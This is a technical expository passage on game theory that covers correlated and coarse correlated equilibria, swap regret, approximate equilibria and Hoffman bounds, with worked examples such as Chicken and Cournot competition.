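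Every distribution on this line still gives each driver a payoff of zero, because the drivers remain indifferent between going and waiting. The mediator can raise their payoffs only by choosing a distribution off the line. For example, picking one driver at random to go gives each of them a payoff of 1/3. Rudov and colleagues show that, for all but exceptional payoffs, if three or more players randomize in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff.

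### Existence without Nash's theorem

Every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, because Nash's theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Schmeidler, in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989), and Nau and McCardle independently found a more elementary proof that uses linear programming duality.

Imagine a contest between the mediator and an outside observer. The observer assigns a weight αᵢ(j, k) ≥ 0 to each possible switch, in which player i plays k after hearing j. If the mediator draws the profile a, the observer scores

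Σᵢ Σₖ αᵢ(aᵢ, k) × [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)],

the weighted sum of what the players would have gained by switching. The mediator picks a distribution P to keep the expected score down. P is a correlated equilibrium exactly when the expected score is at most zero for every choice of weights, because putting all the weight on one switch tests one obedience inequality.

By the minimax theorem, a consequence of linear duality, the order of moves does not matter in a contest like this. So to prove that some single distribution holds the score to zero against all weights, it is enough to show that the mediator can hold it to zero whenever she sees the weights first.

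To do this, we scale the weights so that those on switches away from any one action sum to less than one, and treat αᵢ(j, k) as the fraction of player i's probability on j that moves to k. Repeating this movement leads to a distribution pᵢ in which the probability flowing out of each action equals the probability flowing in. This is a stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. If the mediator draws each player's action independently from pᵢ, the switches leave the frequency of every action unchanged, so they don't affect anyone's expected payoff and the score is exactly zero.

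Suppose that in Chicken the observer puts weight 0.3 on Row's switch from top to bottom and 0.6 on her switch from bottom to top. Row's answer is to play top with probability 2/3. The switches then move probability 0.2 in each direction, so her expected gain from them is zero whatever Column does.

The answer to each set of weights is a product distribution, but this does not prove that a Nash equilibrium exists, because the single distribution that works against all weights is in general a mixture of these answers, and a mixture of product distributions need not be a product distribution. Nash's proof needs a fixed point of an arbitrary continuous rule, whereas this argument needs only a stationary distribution, which is a fixed point of a linear rule. Hart and Schmeidler also extended their result to games with infinitely many actions, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

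### Correlated equilibrium as the absence of arbitrage

Nau and McCardle let the observer bet with the players. A player who chooses j over k presumably expects j to give at least as high a payoff, so they should accept a side bet that applies only if they play j and pays them uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ), the payoff from j minus what k would have given. The observer sets the stakes before knowing what anyone will play. She has an arbitrage against an outcome if some set of stakes makes her money at that outcome and never loses her money overall, whatever the players do. Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if there is no arbitrage against it.

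They illustrate the idea with a game from the economist Douglas Bernheim:

| | left | center | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Row might play top because she expects right, and Column might play right because he expects bottom. Row might play bottom because she expects left, and Column might play left because he expects top. Each choice is a best response to some belief, but the players' predictions of each other's moves cannot both be right.

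The observer can profit from this by betting one unit on every switch away from top, bottom, left and right. If the players choose (top, left), she collects 12 from Row and pays 9 to Column. She earns 3 at every corner of the table, 1 if exactly one player chooses middle or center, and nothing at (middle, center), where no bets apply. She never loses and gains at every other outcome, so only (middle, center) can be jointly coherent.

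Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. The proof uses the same duality, with the observer's stakes in place of the weights. Aumann's 1987 argument for correlated equilibrium assumes that the players start from common probabilities. Nau and McCardle instead derive a common distribution by showing that players who avoid arbitrage as a group act as if they had one, even if they have never discussed it.

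Joint coherence applies to single outcomes, so it rules out less than one might expect. In Chicken, even the crash is jointly coherent, because the mixed Nash equilibrium gives it probability 1/9. The argument also assumes that everyone's payoffs are known and work like money, so that players would accept such bets with an outsider.

### Two-player zero-sum games and their relatives

A two-player zero-sum game has a value v such that Row has a strategy that guarantees her an average of at least v, and Column has one that keeps Row's average to at most v. In any correlated equilibrium Row must expect at least v, since otherwise she would do better to ignore the mediator and use her guarantee. Column must expect at least −v for the same reason. Their payoffs add up to zero, so Row gets exactly v and Column exactly −v, as in every Nash equilibrium.

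Row also cannot get more than v by sticking to any one action, so Column's overall frequencies of play hold her to v. The same reasoning applies to Row's frequencies, so the players would be in a Nash equilibrium if they kept these frequencies but randomized independently. Correlation may still change which actions occur together. *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria* (2010) describes zero-sum games in which the set of correlated equilibria has many more corners than the set of Nash equilibria.

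Players' incentives can conflict in this way even when their payoffs don't sum to zero. In matching pennies, Row wins 1 from Column if their choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose Row also receives a bonus of 3 whenever Column plays left. Row cannot influence the bonus, so it doesn't change how her actions compare, and the obedience inequalities stay the same. Games that are equivalent to a zero-sum game in this sense are called strategically zero-sum. In *Strategically zero-sum games*, Moulin and Vial (1978) proved that these are exactly the games in which correlation cannot improve on any completely mixed Nash equilibrium, one in which every action has positive probability.

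Chicken is not strategically zero-sum, since correlation raises the payoff from 14/3 to as much as 5.25. In matching pennies, one player always wants to switch and the other always wants to stay. In Chicken, both drivers want to switch if they both stop or both go, and neither wants to if one stops and the other goes, so they have common interests that a mediator can use.

### Markets with only one correlated equilibrium

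Correlation also adds nothing if the game has only one correlated equilibrium, which must then be its only Nash equilibrium. This happens in the Cournot model of competition between firms, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Liu (1996), in *Correlated equilibrium of Cournot oligopoly competition*, proved that the model has only one correlated equilibrium when demand and costs are linear, even if the firms' costs differ.

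Suppose that two firms can each produce between 0 and 6 units at no cost, and that the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. In the Nash equilibrium each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3, they would earn 18, so a mediator would have a clear reason to recommend lower output. But the firms would not obey. Increasing output slightly changes firm i's profit at the rate 12 − 2qᵢ − qⱼ. Let xᵢ = qᵢ − 4 be the distance from the equilibrium output, and suppose that each firm moves slightly from its recommendation toward 4, in proportion to that distance. The firms' rates of gain, each calculated as if only that firm moved, add up to

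x₁² + x₂² + (x₁ + x₂)²,

which is positive unless both firms were told to produce 4. Under any distribution that sometimes recommends something else, the average of this sum is positive, so at least one firm gains by producing a little closer to 4 than the mediator recommends.

This is a special case of an argument in Ui's *Correlated equilibrium and concave games* (2007), which covers all games where the corresponding sum is always positive. Abraham Neyman's *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) had already extended Liu's result. In a potential game, a single function of the action profile, the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes their action. For the two firms, the potential is 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂. If players choose from a continuous range and the potential is smooth and strictly concave, like a dome with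 a single peak, the only correlated equilibrium is to play the actions at the peak for certain.

The dome shape is essential. Chicken is also a potential game, with potential 0 if both players stop, 1 if exactly one stops and −1 if they crash. But this potential has two separate peaks, (top, right) and (bottom, left), so a mediator can produce correlated equilibria that are not Nash equilibria.

Forges and Ray connect interest in coarse correlated equilibrium to the failure of correlation to help in such standard economic models. Coarse correlated equilibrium allows more distributions and can sometimes do better.

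Uniqueness helps predict what the players will do. Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel (2019), in *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium*, consider players who are nearly certain of their own payoffs. They prove, for games whose payoffs satisfy certain continuity conditions, that every equilibrium of the uncertain game stays close to a given Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when that Nash equilibrium is the original game's only correlated equilibrium. By the result of Rudov and colleagues, at most two players can randomize in such an equilibrium. All three drivers randomize in their mixed equilibrium, so it could not be the only correlated equilibrium, whatever the payoffs.

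## Correlated regret: the gain from deviating after a recommendation, and what a small value certifies

A distribution is a correlated equilibrium only if it satisfies every obedience inequality. This test rejects a plan that lets a driver gain a hundredth of a payoff unit by disobeying, just as it rejects one that sends her into a certain crash. It is also stricter than many uses require. A distribution estimated from data, rounded on a computer or reached by trial and error will usually violate some inequality slightly. Correlated regret measures how much a player can gain from such a violation.

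### Pairwise regret, conditional gain and correlated regret

Take a distribution P and a player i, and suppose that everyone else obeys. The pairwise regret of j against k is the expected gain from playing k whenever the mediator recommends j and obeying otherwise:

Rᵢ(j, k) = Σ P(j, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ)],

where the sum runs over everything the others might play. This is the left-hand side of the obedience inequality with its sign reversed, so P is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no pairwise regret is positive. Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, illustrate the idea with an investor who should have bought Microsoft every time she bought IBM.

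Pairwise regret averages over all draws, including those in which the player hears something other than j. Dividing it by Pᵢ(j), the probability of hearing j, gives the conditional gain, the amount a player who has just heard j expects to gain by switching to k. Let Gᵢ(j) be the largest conditional gain over all actions k. It is never below zero because k can be j itself, in which case the player obeys and gains nothing.

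Player i's correlated regret adds up the best weighted gains over all recommendations:

Rᵢ(P) = Σⱼ maxₖ Rᵢ(j, k) = Σⱼ Pᵢ(j) × Gᵢ(j).

Suppose two independent fair coins choose the recommendations in Chicken. Whichever recommendation Row gets, stopping pays her 4 on average and going pays 3.5. She therefore gains nothing by deviating from "top" (stop), but would gain 0.5 by stopping when told "bottom" (go). She is told "bottom" half the time, so her correlated regret is 0.25.

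Most of the literature calls this quantity swap regret, a name that Blum and Mansour introduced. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, trace the idea to Foster and Vohra's 1998 work on weather forecasting. If it rains on only half of the days for which a forecaster announces a 70 percent chance, she would have done better to replace every "70" with "50". Peng and Rubinstein also note that some authors use "internal regret" to mean swap regret, although the term usually means the largest pairwise regret.

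### Why one sum covers every deviation rule

A deviation rule f assigns an action f(j) to every recommendation j. Its expected gain is

Σⱼ Rᵢ(j, f(j)),

and the best rule picks the best response in every term. Its gain is Σⱼ maxₖ Rᵢ(j, k), which is the correlated regret. A sum of N maxima, for a player with N actions, therefore gives the maximum over all Nᴺ rules.

Allowing randomized deviation rules does not increase correlated regret, as Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) point out in *Computational Rationalization*. The gain from a randomized rule is a weighted average of the gains from the deterministic rules it mixes, so it cannot exceed the largest of those gains.

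Correlated regret is never negative, because the deviation rules it maximizes over include always obeying, which gains zero. Fixed-action regret, the largest gain from ignoring the mediator and always playing one action, can be negative because always obeying is not among its options.

Each pairwise regret is linear in P, and a player's correlated regret is a sum of maxima of these, so it is convex. Mixing two plans therefore gives each player at most the weighted average of the two regrets. Suppose one plan for Chicken always tells both drivers to stop, which leaves each with a regret of 1, and another is the traffic light, which leaves them with none. The mediator flips a fair coin to choose between them. If everyone sees the coin, each driver's regret is the average, 0.5. If only the mediator sees it, a driver told to stop cannot tell whether the other was told to stop or to go, and the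 regret falls to zero.

### The gap between one switch and many

The largest pairwise regret and the correlated regret bound each other. A rule that changes a single response is still a rule, so correlated regret is at least as large as every pairwise regret. In the other direction, correlated regret is a sum of N terms, none of which exceeds the largest pairwise regret (or zero, if every switch loses). Hence

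largest pairwise regret ≤ correlated regret ≤ N × largest pairwise regret.

Waugh and colleagues prove this as a lemma, and Ganor and Karthik C. S. prove it in terms of switching rules in *Communication Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Player Games* (2017).

The two quantities differ by the full factor N only if the weighted gain is the same for every recommendation. This can happen in Chicken, where N is 2. Suppose the mediator tells both drivers to stop with probability 2/3 and both to go with probability 1/3. A driver told to stop knows the other will stop too, and gains 1 by going. A driver told to go will crash if both obey, and gains 2 by stopping. The weighted gains are 2/3 × 1 and 1/3 × 2, so both pairwise regrets are 2/3 and the correlated regret is 4/3.

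The gap between correlated regret and the largest pairwise regret grows with the number of actions. Let two players each pick a number from 1 to N. Column gets 1 if the numbers match. Row gets 1 if her number is one higher than his, with 1 counting as one higher than N. All other payoffs are 0. The mediator picks a number uniformly at random and recommends it to both. Row always gets 0 if she obeys and always gets 1 if she adds one to every recommendation. Her correlated regret is therefore 1, the largest possible when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But each pairwise regret is at most 1/N, because she hears each number with probability 1/N.

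Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, show that pairwise regret can be small almost regardless of the payoffs. If a mediator picks one of k numbers at random and recommends it to everyone, each recommendation arrives with probability 1/k. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player who changes their response to one recommendation therefore gains at most 1/k in any game. With many actions, a fixed bound on pairwise regret rules out almost nothing.

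### The certificate

A distribution P is an ε-correlated equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε from any deviation rule. The results above turn this into a test that one can carry out:

- P is a correlated equilibrium exactly when every player's correlated regret is zero.
- P is an ε-correlated equilibrium exactly when every player's correlated regret is at most ε.

In the exact case, if all the obedience inequalities hold, then no pairwise regret is positive. Obeying is therefore a best response to every recommendation, and every term of the sum is zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero, every term is zero because none is negative. So no pairwise regret is positive, and all the inequalities hold. The approximate case follows because the sum equals the largest gain from any rule.

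For a player with ten actions, the test computes 90 pairwise regrets, takes the largest for each recommended action, and adds these ten maxima. When ε is zero, it is enough to check that none of the 90 regrets is positive, but a positive ε requires the sum, because all 90 regrets can be at most ε while the correlated regret is 10ε.

Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026), in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, call the larger of the two players' regrets the correlated-equilibrium gap. The gap is the smallest ε for which a distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium.

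A small regret limits how often the mediator can recommend bad actions. Suppose one action gives a player at least d less than another, whatever the others do. Each time the mediator recommends the worse action, the player could gain at least d by switching, so an ε-correlated equilibrium can recommend it with probability at most ε/d. Mansour, Kirshenbaum and Sela (2010), in *Computational Game Theory*, give this argument for repeated play. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, top gives Row 4 less than bottom if Column plays left and 1 less if he plays right, so d = 1. The plan that alternates between (top, right) and (bottom, left) on a shared coin recommends top half the time, and Row's regret is exactly 0.5, so the bound is tight.

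In a two-player zero-sum game, a small regret also nearly determines the payoffs. By the same argument that gives Row exactly the value v in every correlated equilibrium, her payoff in an ε-correlated equilibrium is within ε of v. If she played independently with the same overall frequencies, she would guarantee herself at least v − 2ε.

### Independent play gives the ordinary Nash gain

If P is a product distribution, recommendations carry no information about the others, so the best alternative is always a best response to p₋ᵢ. Weighting the conditional gains by pᵢ(j) and adding them up gives

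Rᵢ(P) = maxₖ uᵢ(k, p₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ).

For a product distribution, a player's correlated regret is the gain from switching to a best response, as in the ordinary theory of Nash equilibrium. For the two fair coins it is 4 − 3.75 = 0.25, which matches the sum over recommendations. An ε-correlated equilibrium that is a product distribution is thus an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

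Pairwise regret lacks this property. If a player mixes evenly over N actions, each pairwise regret is 1/N of the payoff difference between two actions. Peng and Rubinstein point out that uniform mixing by every player therefore always passes the pairwise test with ε = 1/N, even though it can be a very poor reply to the other players.

### Buying payoff with regret in Chicken

Let the mediator recommend (top, left), where both drivers stop, with probability x, and each of the two cells where only one driver stops with probability (1 − x)/2. The crash never occurs. Each driver's expected payoff is

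6x + (7 + 2) × (1 − x)/2 = 4.5 + 1.5x.

Row's pairwise regret of top against bottom is P(top, left) − 2 × P(top, right) = x − 2 × (1 − x)/2 = 2x − 1. When Row is told "bottom", Column is sure to stop, and Row would lose 1 by switching. So Row's correlated regret is max(0, 2x − 1), and Column's is the same by symmetry.

| x | Probability of hearing "stop" | Expected payoff | Correlated regret | Conditional gain after "stop" |
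|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (traffic light) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 (Aumann's plan) | 0.67 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 1 (both always stop) | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 0.5, a driver in Chicken who hears "stop" thinks the other will stop with probability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, which makes the driver indifferent between stopping and going. At x = 0.6, that probability rises to 3/4. Stopping then has an expected payoff of 5 and going has 5.25, so the conditional gain from going is 0.25. The driver hears "stop" 80 percent of the time, so the regret is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

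If the players tolerate a regret of ε, the mediator can raise x to (1 + ε)/2, which adds 0.75ε to each driver's payoff. No other ε-correlated equilibrium of Chicken has a higher total payoff. The extra payoff is therefore smaller than the regret it requires. For example, raising each driver's payoff from 5.25 to 5.4 means allowing each a regret of 0.2.

### A mediator that makes mistakes

In the crossing with three drivers, a driver gets 1 for going alone, −3 for colliding and 0 for waiting. The mediator should send one driver at random, but suppose that with probability δ it sends a random pair instead. The drivers know δ.

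A given driver goes alone with probability (1 − δ)/3 and collides with probability 2δ/3. The expected gain from waiting after hearing "go" is therefore

3 × 2δ/3 − (1 − δ)/3 = (7δ − 1)/3.

A driver who hears "wait" knows that at least one other driver will go, so going would mean a collision. If the mediator errs in a fraction δ of draws, the correlated regret is max(0, (7δ − 1)/3), which is zero until δ exceeds 1/7. At δ = 1/5, the regret is 2/15, or about 0.13. Each driver then hears "go" in 40 percent of the draws, so the expected gain from deviating after hearing "go" is (2/15)/0.4 = 1/3.

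Each driver's payoff from obeying is (1 − 7δ)/3. Above the threshold, the regret is exactly how far this payoff falls below the payoff from staying out of the crossing altogether. Small errors leave the incentive to obey intact because the original plan satisfies its inequalities strictly, but they still lower each driver's payoff. At δ = 0.1, the regret is zero and the payoff has fallen from 0.33 to 0.1.

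### Three meanings of "ε"

The term "ε-correlated equilibrium" does not always refer to the same condition. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, replace the zero in each obedience inequality with ε, which bounds pairwise regret. Blum and Mansour, Babichenko and colleagues, and Soleymani and colleagues bound the gain from every deviation rule by ε. A third option is to bound every conditional gain, so that no player who has just heard a recommendation can gain more than ε by disobeying it. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024), which studies games where players are uncertain about the payoffs, uses a condition almost this strong.

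If every conditional gain is at most ε, then so is correlated regret, because it is a weighted average of the conditional gains. If correlated regret is at most ε, then so is every pairwise regret. The bounds are weaker in the other direction. Pairwise regrets of at most ε guarantee only that correlated regret is at most Nε, and a correlated regret of ε guarantees only that the conditional gain after recommendation j is at most ε/Pᵢ(j).

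Row's numbers under four plans show how far apart the three measures can be:

| Plan | Largest pairwise regret | Correlated regret | Largest conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, two separate fair coins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chicken, both stop (2/3) or both go (1/3) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Number game with 100 actions | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken, Column always goes and Row goes once in 1,000 draws | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2 |

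In the last plan, the mediator almost always recommends (top, right), but once in a thousand draws it recommends the crash. When Row hears "bottom", she knows that Column is going, and she can gain 2 by stopping, the largest gain from any switch in Chicken. But her correlated regret is only 0.002. The plan is therefore a 0.002-correlated equilibrium, even though we should not expect her to obey the recommendation to play bottom.

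*Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) finds the same pattern where the incentives concern people's private characteristics, or types. Checking incentives on average is equivalent to checking them type by type when ε is zero, but when ε is positive, the average condition allows rarer types to have larger gains from deviating. It still prevents a substantial share of types from having large gains.

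One can make "a substantial share" exact for recommendations. If a player's correlated regret is at most δ², recommendations with a conditional gain above δ have total probability at most δ, since otherwise they alone would contribute more than δ². For example, if the regret is 0.0001, then at least 99 percent of the time the player receives a recommendation with a conditional gain of at most 0.01. Conversely, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the conditional gain exceeds δ with probability at most δ, the regret is at most 2δ, because the recommendations with gains above δ contribute at most δ and so do the rest. So a small correlated regret is equivalent to the player having little to gain from deviating, with high probability over recommendations.

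A drawback of bounding conditional gains is that the bound can change abruptly. If Row's probability of hearing "bottom" in the last plan shrinks to one in a million, her conditional gain after "bottom" is still 2, and it disappears only when the probability reaches zero. Correlated regret shrinks smoothly to zero with that probability, so it is the more stable measure when a distribution is only approximately known. The conditional gain is the better guide to what a particular player will do after a particular message.

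The choice also determines which mathematical results are nontrivial. Ganor and Karthik C. S. proved that two players who each know only their own payoffs may have to exchange a number of bits proportional to N to find an approximate equilibrium in the pairwise sense. Their proof holds for ε up to 1/(24N³). At ε = 1/N the players need no communication, because one distribution passes the pairwise test whatever the payoffs are.

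### Units, averages and other people's losses

Correlated regret is measured in payoff units, so its size means little without the range of the payoffs. Babichenko and colleagues, like most authors who prove general bounds, rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. In Chicken the payoffs range from 0 to 7, so a regret of 0.2 becomes about 0.029 on that scale.

Rescaling by the payoff range can also mislead. Suppose Row receives a bonus of 93 whenever Column stops. She cannot influence the bonus, so all her pairwise regrets stay the same. But her payoffs now range from 0 to 100, and the rescaled regret drops to 0.002. Dividing by the largest gain a player can make by changing only their own action avoids this, because the bonus cancels out of every such gain.

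With many players, the average regret can be small even when a few players have large regrets. For example, fifty pairs of drivers play Chicken at separate crossings. The mediator uses the plan with x = 0.5 at forty-nine crossings and tells both drivers to stop at the fiftieth. Two of the hundred drivers have a regret of 1 and the rest have none. The average is 0.02, but the combined plan is an ε-correlated equilibrium only for ε of at least 1, because the definition takes the maximum over players.

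Regret also does not measure the harm that a deviation does to others. In Chicken with x = 0.6, Row gains 0.2 by going on every draw, which raises her payoff from 5.4 to 5.6 and lowers Column's from 5.4 to 1.6. If both drivers do this, they always crash and both get 0. Each player's regret is calculated assuming that everyone else obeys, so adding up several players' regrets does not predict what happens when they all deviate.

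These calculations assume the payoffs are known. Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, study a coordinator who knows them only approximately, for example one that allocates landing sites to aircraft from competing queues. If the error in every difference between two of a player's payoffs is at most η, the error in the correlated regret is also at most η, because the probabilities of the recommendations add up to one.

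Even a small error in the payoffs can matter when a plan leaves no slack, and plans that maximize total payoff often leave none. At x = 0.5 in Chicken, the inequality for "stop" holds with equality. If going while the other driver stops is actually worth 7.1 to Row instead of 7, her regret is 0.05. Im and colleagues let the coordinator require each obedience inequality to hold with a chosen probability, which adds a safety margin proportional to how uncertain the payoffs are and to how often the recommendation arrives.

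In Chicken, lowering x from 0.5 to 0.45 would reduce each driver's payoff by 0.075, but the drivers would stay obedient even if the coordinator had underestimated the gain from going by up to 0.14. In simulations by Im and colleagues, intermediate levels of confidence reduced the system's actual cost by up to 35 percent. Requiring more confidence than that did not always help, because it left the coordinator with fewer plans to choose from.

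### A small gain does not mean a short distance

A distribution with a tiny regret can be far from every exact correlated equilibrium, as in the following game. Each of two players can do the other a favor that raises the recipient's payoff by 1 and lowers the giver's by 0.01.

| | favor | no favor |
|---|---|---|
| **favor** | 0.99, 0.99 | −0.01, 1 |
| **no favor** | 1, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

Withholding the favor always gives a player 0.01 more than doing it, so in the only correlated equilibrium neither player does the favor and both get 0. If a mediator always recommends that both do it, each player has a regret of 0.01 and gets 0.99. To reach the exact equilibrium, the mediator would have to move all of the probability to a different cell, and each player's payoff would fall from 0.99 to 0. Reducing the 0.01 gain from withholding brings the regret as close to zero as one likes, but the mediator's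 distribution stays just as far from the equilibrium.

*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) distinguishes points that "almost" solve a problem from points that are "near" a solution. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) notes that an ε-equilibrium need not be near an exact Nash equilibrium.

If P is close to a correlated equilibrium, every player's regret at P is small. Let d be the distance from P to the set of correlated equilibria, defined as the least probability that must be moved between cells to turn P into one of them. Let D be the most that any player can gain or lose by changing only their own action. Moving an amount d of probability changes the expected gain from any rule by at most 2Dd. No rule has a positive expected gain at a correlated equilibrium, so no player's regret at P exceeds 2Dd.

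For the converse one needs a theorem about linear inequalities. Hoffman (1952), in *On Approximate Solutions of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, proved that if such a system has a solution, a point that almost satisfies it is close to a solution. More precisely, there is a constant c such that every point lies within c times its violation of the inequalities from some solution. The correlated equilibria of a game are the solutions of the obedience inequalities, together with the conditions that the probabilities are not negative and add up to one. The system always has a solution because every finite game has a correlated equilibrium. So for each game there is a constant C with

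distance from P to the nearest correlated equilibrium ≤ C × (largest regret of any player).

The idea of the proof is to compare a point outside the set of solutions with the nearest solution. Only the inequalities that hold with equality at that solution matter for the distance. For each group of such inequalities, the violation grows at least in proportion to the distance, at some positive rate. A finite system has only finitely many groups, so the smallest of these rates is positive, and c is its reciprocal.

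In the game of favors, C is 200. Suppose Row does the favor with probability p and Column with probability q. Their regrets are 0.01p and 0.01q. The amount of probability to be moved is the probability that someone does a favor, which is at most p + q and therefore at most 200 times the larger regret. The bound is exact when the mediator picks one player at random to do a favor, because each player's regret is then 0.005 and all of the probability has to move. If doing the favor lowers a player's payoff by c instead of 0.01, the constant is 2/c, so no single constant works for all games, even if the payoffs always lie between −1 and 1.

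For the plans in Chicken with x above 0.5, the nearest correlated equilibrium is the one at x = 0.5. The distance to it is x − 0.5, which is half the regret, so at x = 0.6 the mediator has to move a tenth of the probability to reach it.

The constant is hard to find for larger games. In *New characterizations of Hoffman constants for systems of linear constraints*, Peña, Vera and Zuluaga (2019) describe even approximating it as notoriously difficult. They express the smallest valid constant as a maximum over certain groups of inequalities. They also treat the case in which some constraints are easy to satisfy exactly, such as the requirement here that probabilities add up to one. An older method searches all groups and works only for very small systems. A two-player game with ten actions per player has 180 obedience inequalities, and so 2¹⁸⁰ groups.

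Hoffman observed that the theorem is useful even when the constant is unknown, because any procedure that drives the violations to zero must also approach the set of solutions. Hart and Mas-Colell reach the same conclusion for correlated equilibrium by showing that, if the pairwise regrets of a sequence of distributions shrink to zero, the limit of any convergent subsequence satisfies the obedience inequalities. Their argument does not bound how fast the distance to the set of correlated equilibria shrinks. By Hoffman's theorem, that distance is at most a constant times the regret in a fixed game. The theorem requires linear inequalities, so it does not carry over to Nash equilibrium.

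### Bounding a result instead of a distance

Someone who cares about a particular result, such as total payoff or an auctioneer's revenue, can often do without the distance. Take the two obedience inequalities for "stop" in Chicken and allow each driver some regret. With R₁ and R₂ for the drivers' regrets,

P(top, left) ≤ 2 × P(top, right) + R₁ and P(top, left) ≤ 2 × P(bottom, left) + R₂.

Because the probabilities sum to one, adding these inequalities gives P(top, left) ≤ 1/2 + (R₁ + R₂)/4. The total payoff is at most 9 plus 3 times this probability, and therefore at most 10.5 + 0.75 × (R₁ + R₂). The factor 0.75 is how much a unit of regret can change the total, and it comes from weighting the inequalities as in the duality argument for existence.

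*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) uses weights of this kind to study auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bids are multiples of 1/k between 0 and 1. In an exact correlated equilibrium, the auctioneer's revenue is at most a small multiple of 1/k below the second-highest valuation. Ipsen and Skoulakis prove that in an ε-correlated equilibrium the gap is at most 3/k plus an amount of order εk². Their proof uses only the bounds on pairwise regret, so it also covers the weaker definition of ε.

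A finer grid of bids thus shrinks one term and increases the other. With k = 100, the factor k² is 10,000, so the regret must be far below 1/10,000 for the guarantee to be useful. This is still a large improvement on earlier arguments, in which the factor multiplying ε grows faster than any fixed power of k. Ipsen and Skoulakis also construct a two-bidder auction in which an ε-correlated equilibrium loses an amount proportional to ε in addition to the loss from the grid. Some loss from regret is therefore unavoidable, but the gap between ε and εk² is wide, and their simulations suggest that bidders who keep their regret low approach the second-highest valuation faster than the proof guarantees.

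## Regret against one fixed action, and the weaker equilibrium it certifies

Correlated regret lets a player respond to each recommendation separately. Fixed-action regret, which most of the literature calls external regret, allows only one alternative to obedience: ignoring the mediator and playing the same action every time. It is the most that player i could gain in this way while everyone else obeys:

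Eᵢ(P) = maxₖ Σⱼ Rᵢ(j, k),

where Rᵢ(j, k) is the pairwise regret of j against k and the sum runs over all recommendations j. Correlated regret is Σⱼ maxₖ Rᵢ(j, k), so the two formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Fixed-action regret is never the larger of the two, because correlated regret lets the player pick a different k for each recommendation.

### Accepting or refusing in advance

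A distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no player has positive fixed-action regret. Forges and Ray describe it as an equilibrium of a game in which each player decides, before hearing any recommendation, whether to commit to the mediator's plan or choose their own action. A player who commits can't back out after hearing the recommendation. Every correlated equilibrium (CE) is a CCE, because refusing the plan and playing a fixed action k has the same effect as a deviation rule that answers every recommendation with k.

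Moulin and Vial proposed the concept in 1978 as a simple extension of Aumann's idea. Forges and Ray trace its later names. Some authors called it "weak correlated equilibrium", and others rediscovered it as the "Hannan set", after Hannan's 1957 work on repeated play. The word "coarse" comes from a 2004 book by Peyton Young.

Moulin and Vial's own example is a game with three actions per player:

| | left | center | right |
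|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The mediator picks (top, left), (middle, center) or (bottom, right) with probability 1/3 each. Row's expected payoff from obeying is (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4, and Column's is also 4. If Row commits to one action instead, Column still plays each of his actions a third of the time, so she expects 8/3 from top, 8/3 from middle and 1 from bottom. Her fixed-action regret is therefore 8/3 − 4 = −4/3. Column's regret is the same, so the plan is a CCE.

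Row's pairwise regrets show why the plan is not a CE:

| Row hears | Switch to top | Switch to middle | Switch to bottom | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| middle | −2 | 0 | −7/3 | 0 |
| bottom | 2/3 | −2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| **Total** | −4/3 | −4/3 | −3 | 2/3 |

The first three totals are the gains from always playing one action, and the largest, −4/3, is the fixed-action regret. The last total, 2/3, is the correlated regret, and it comes entirely from the recommendation "bottom". When Row hears it, she knows that Column will play right, so she can get 4 from top instead of 2. Similarly, when Column hears "center", he would get 4 from left instead of 2.

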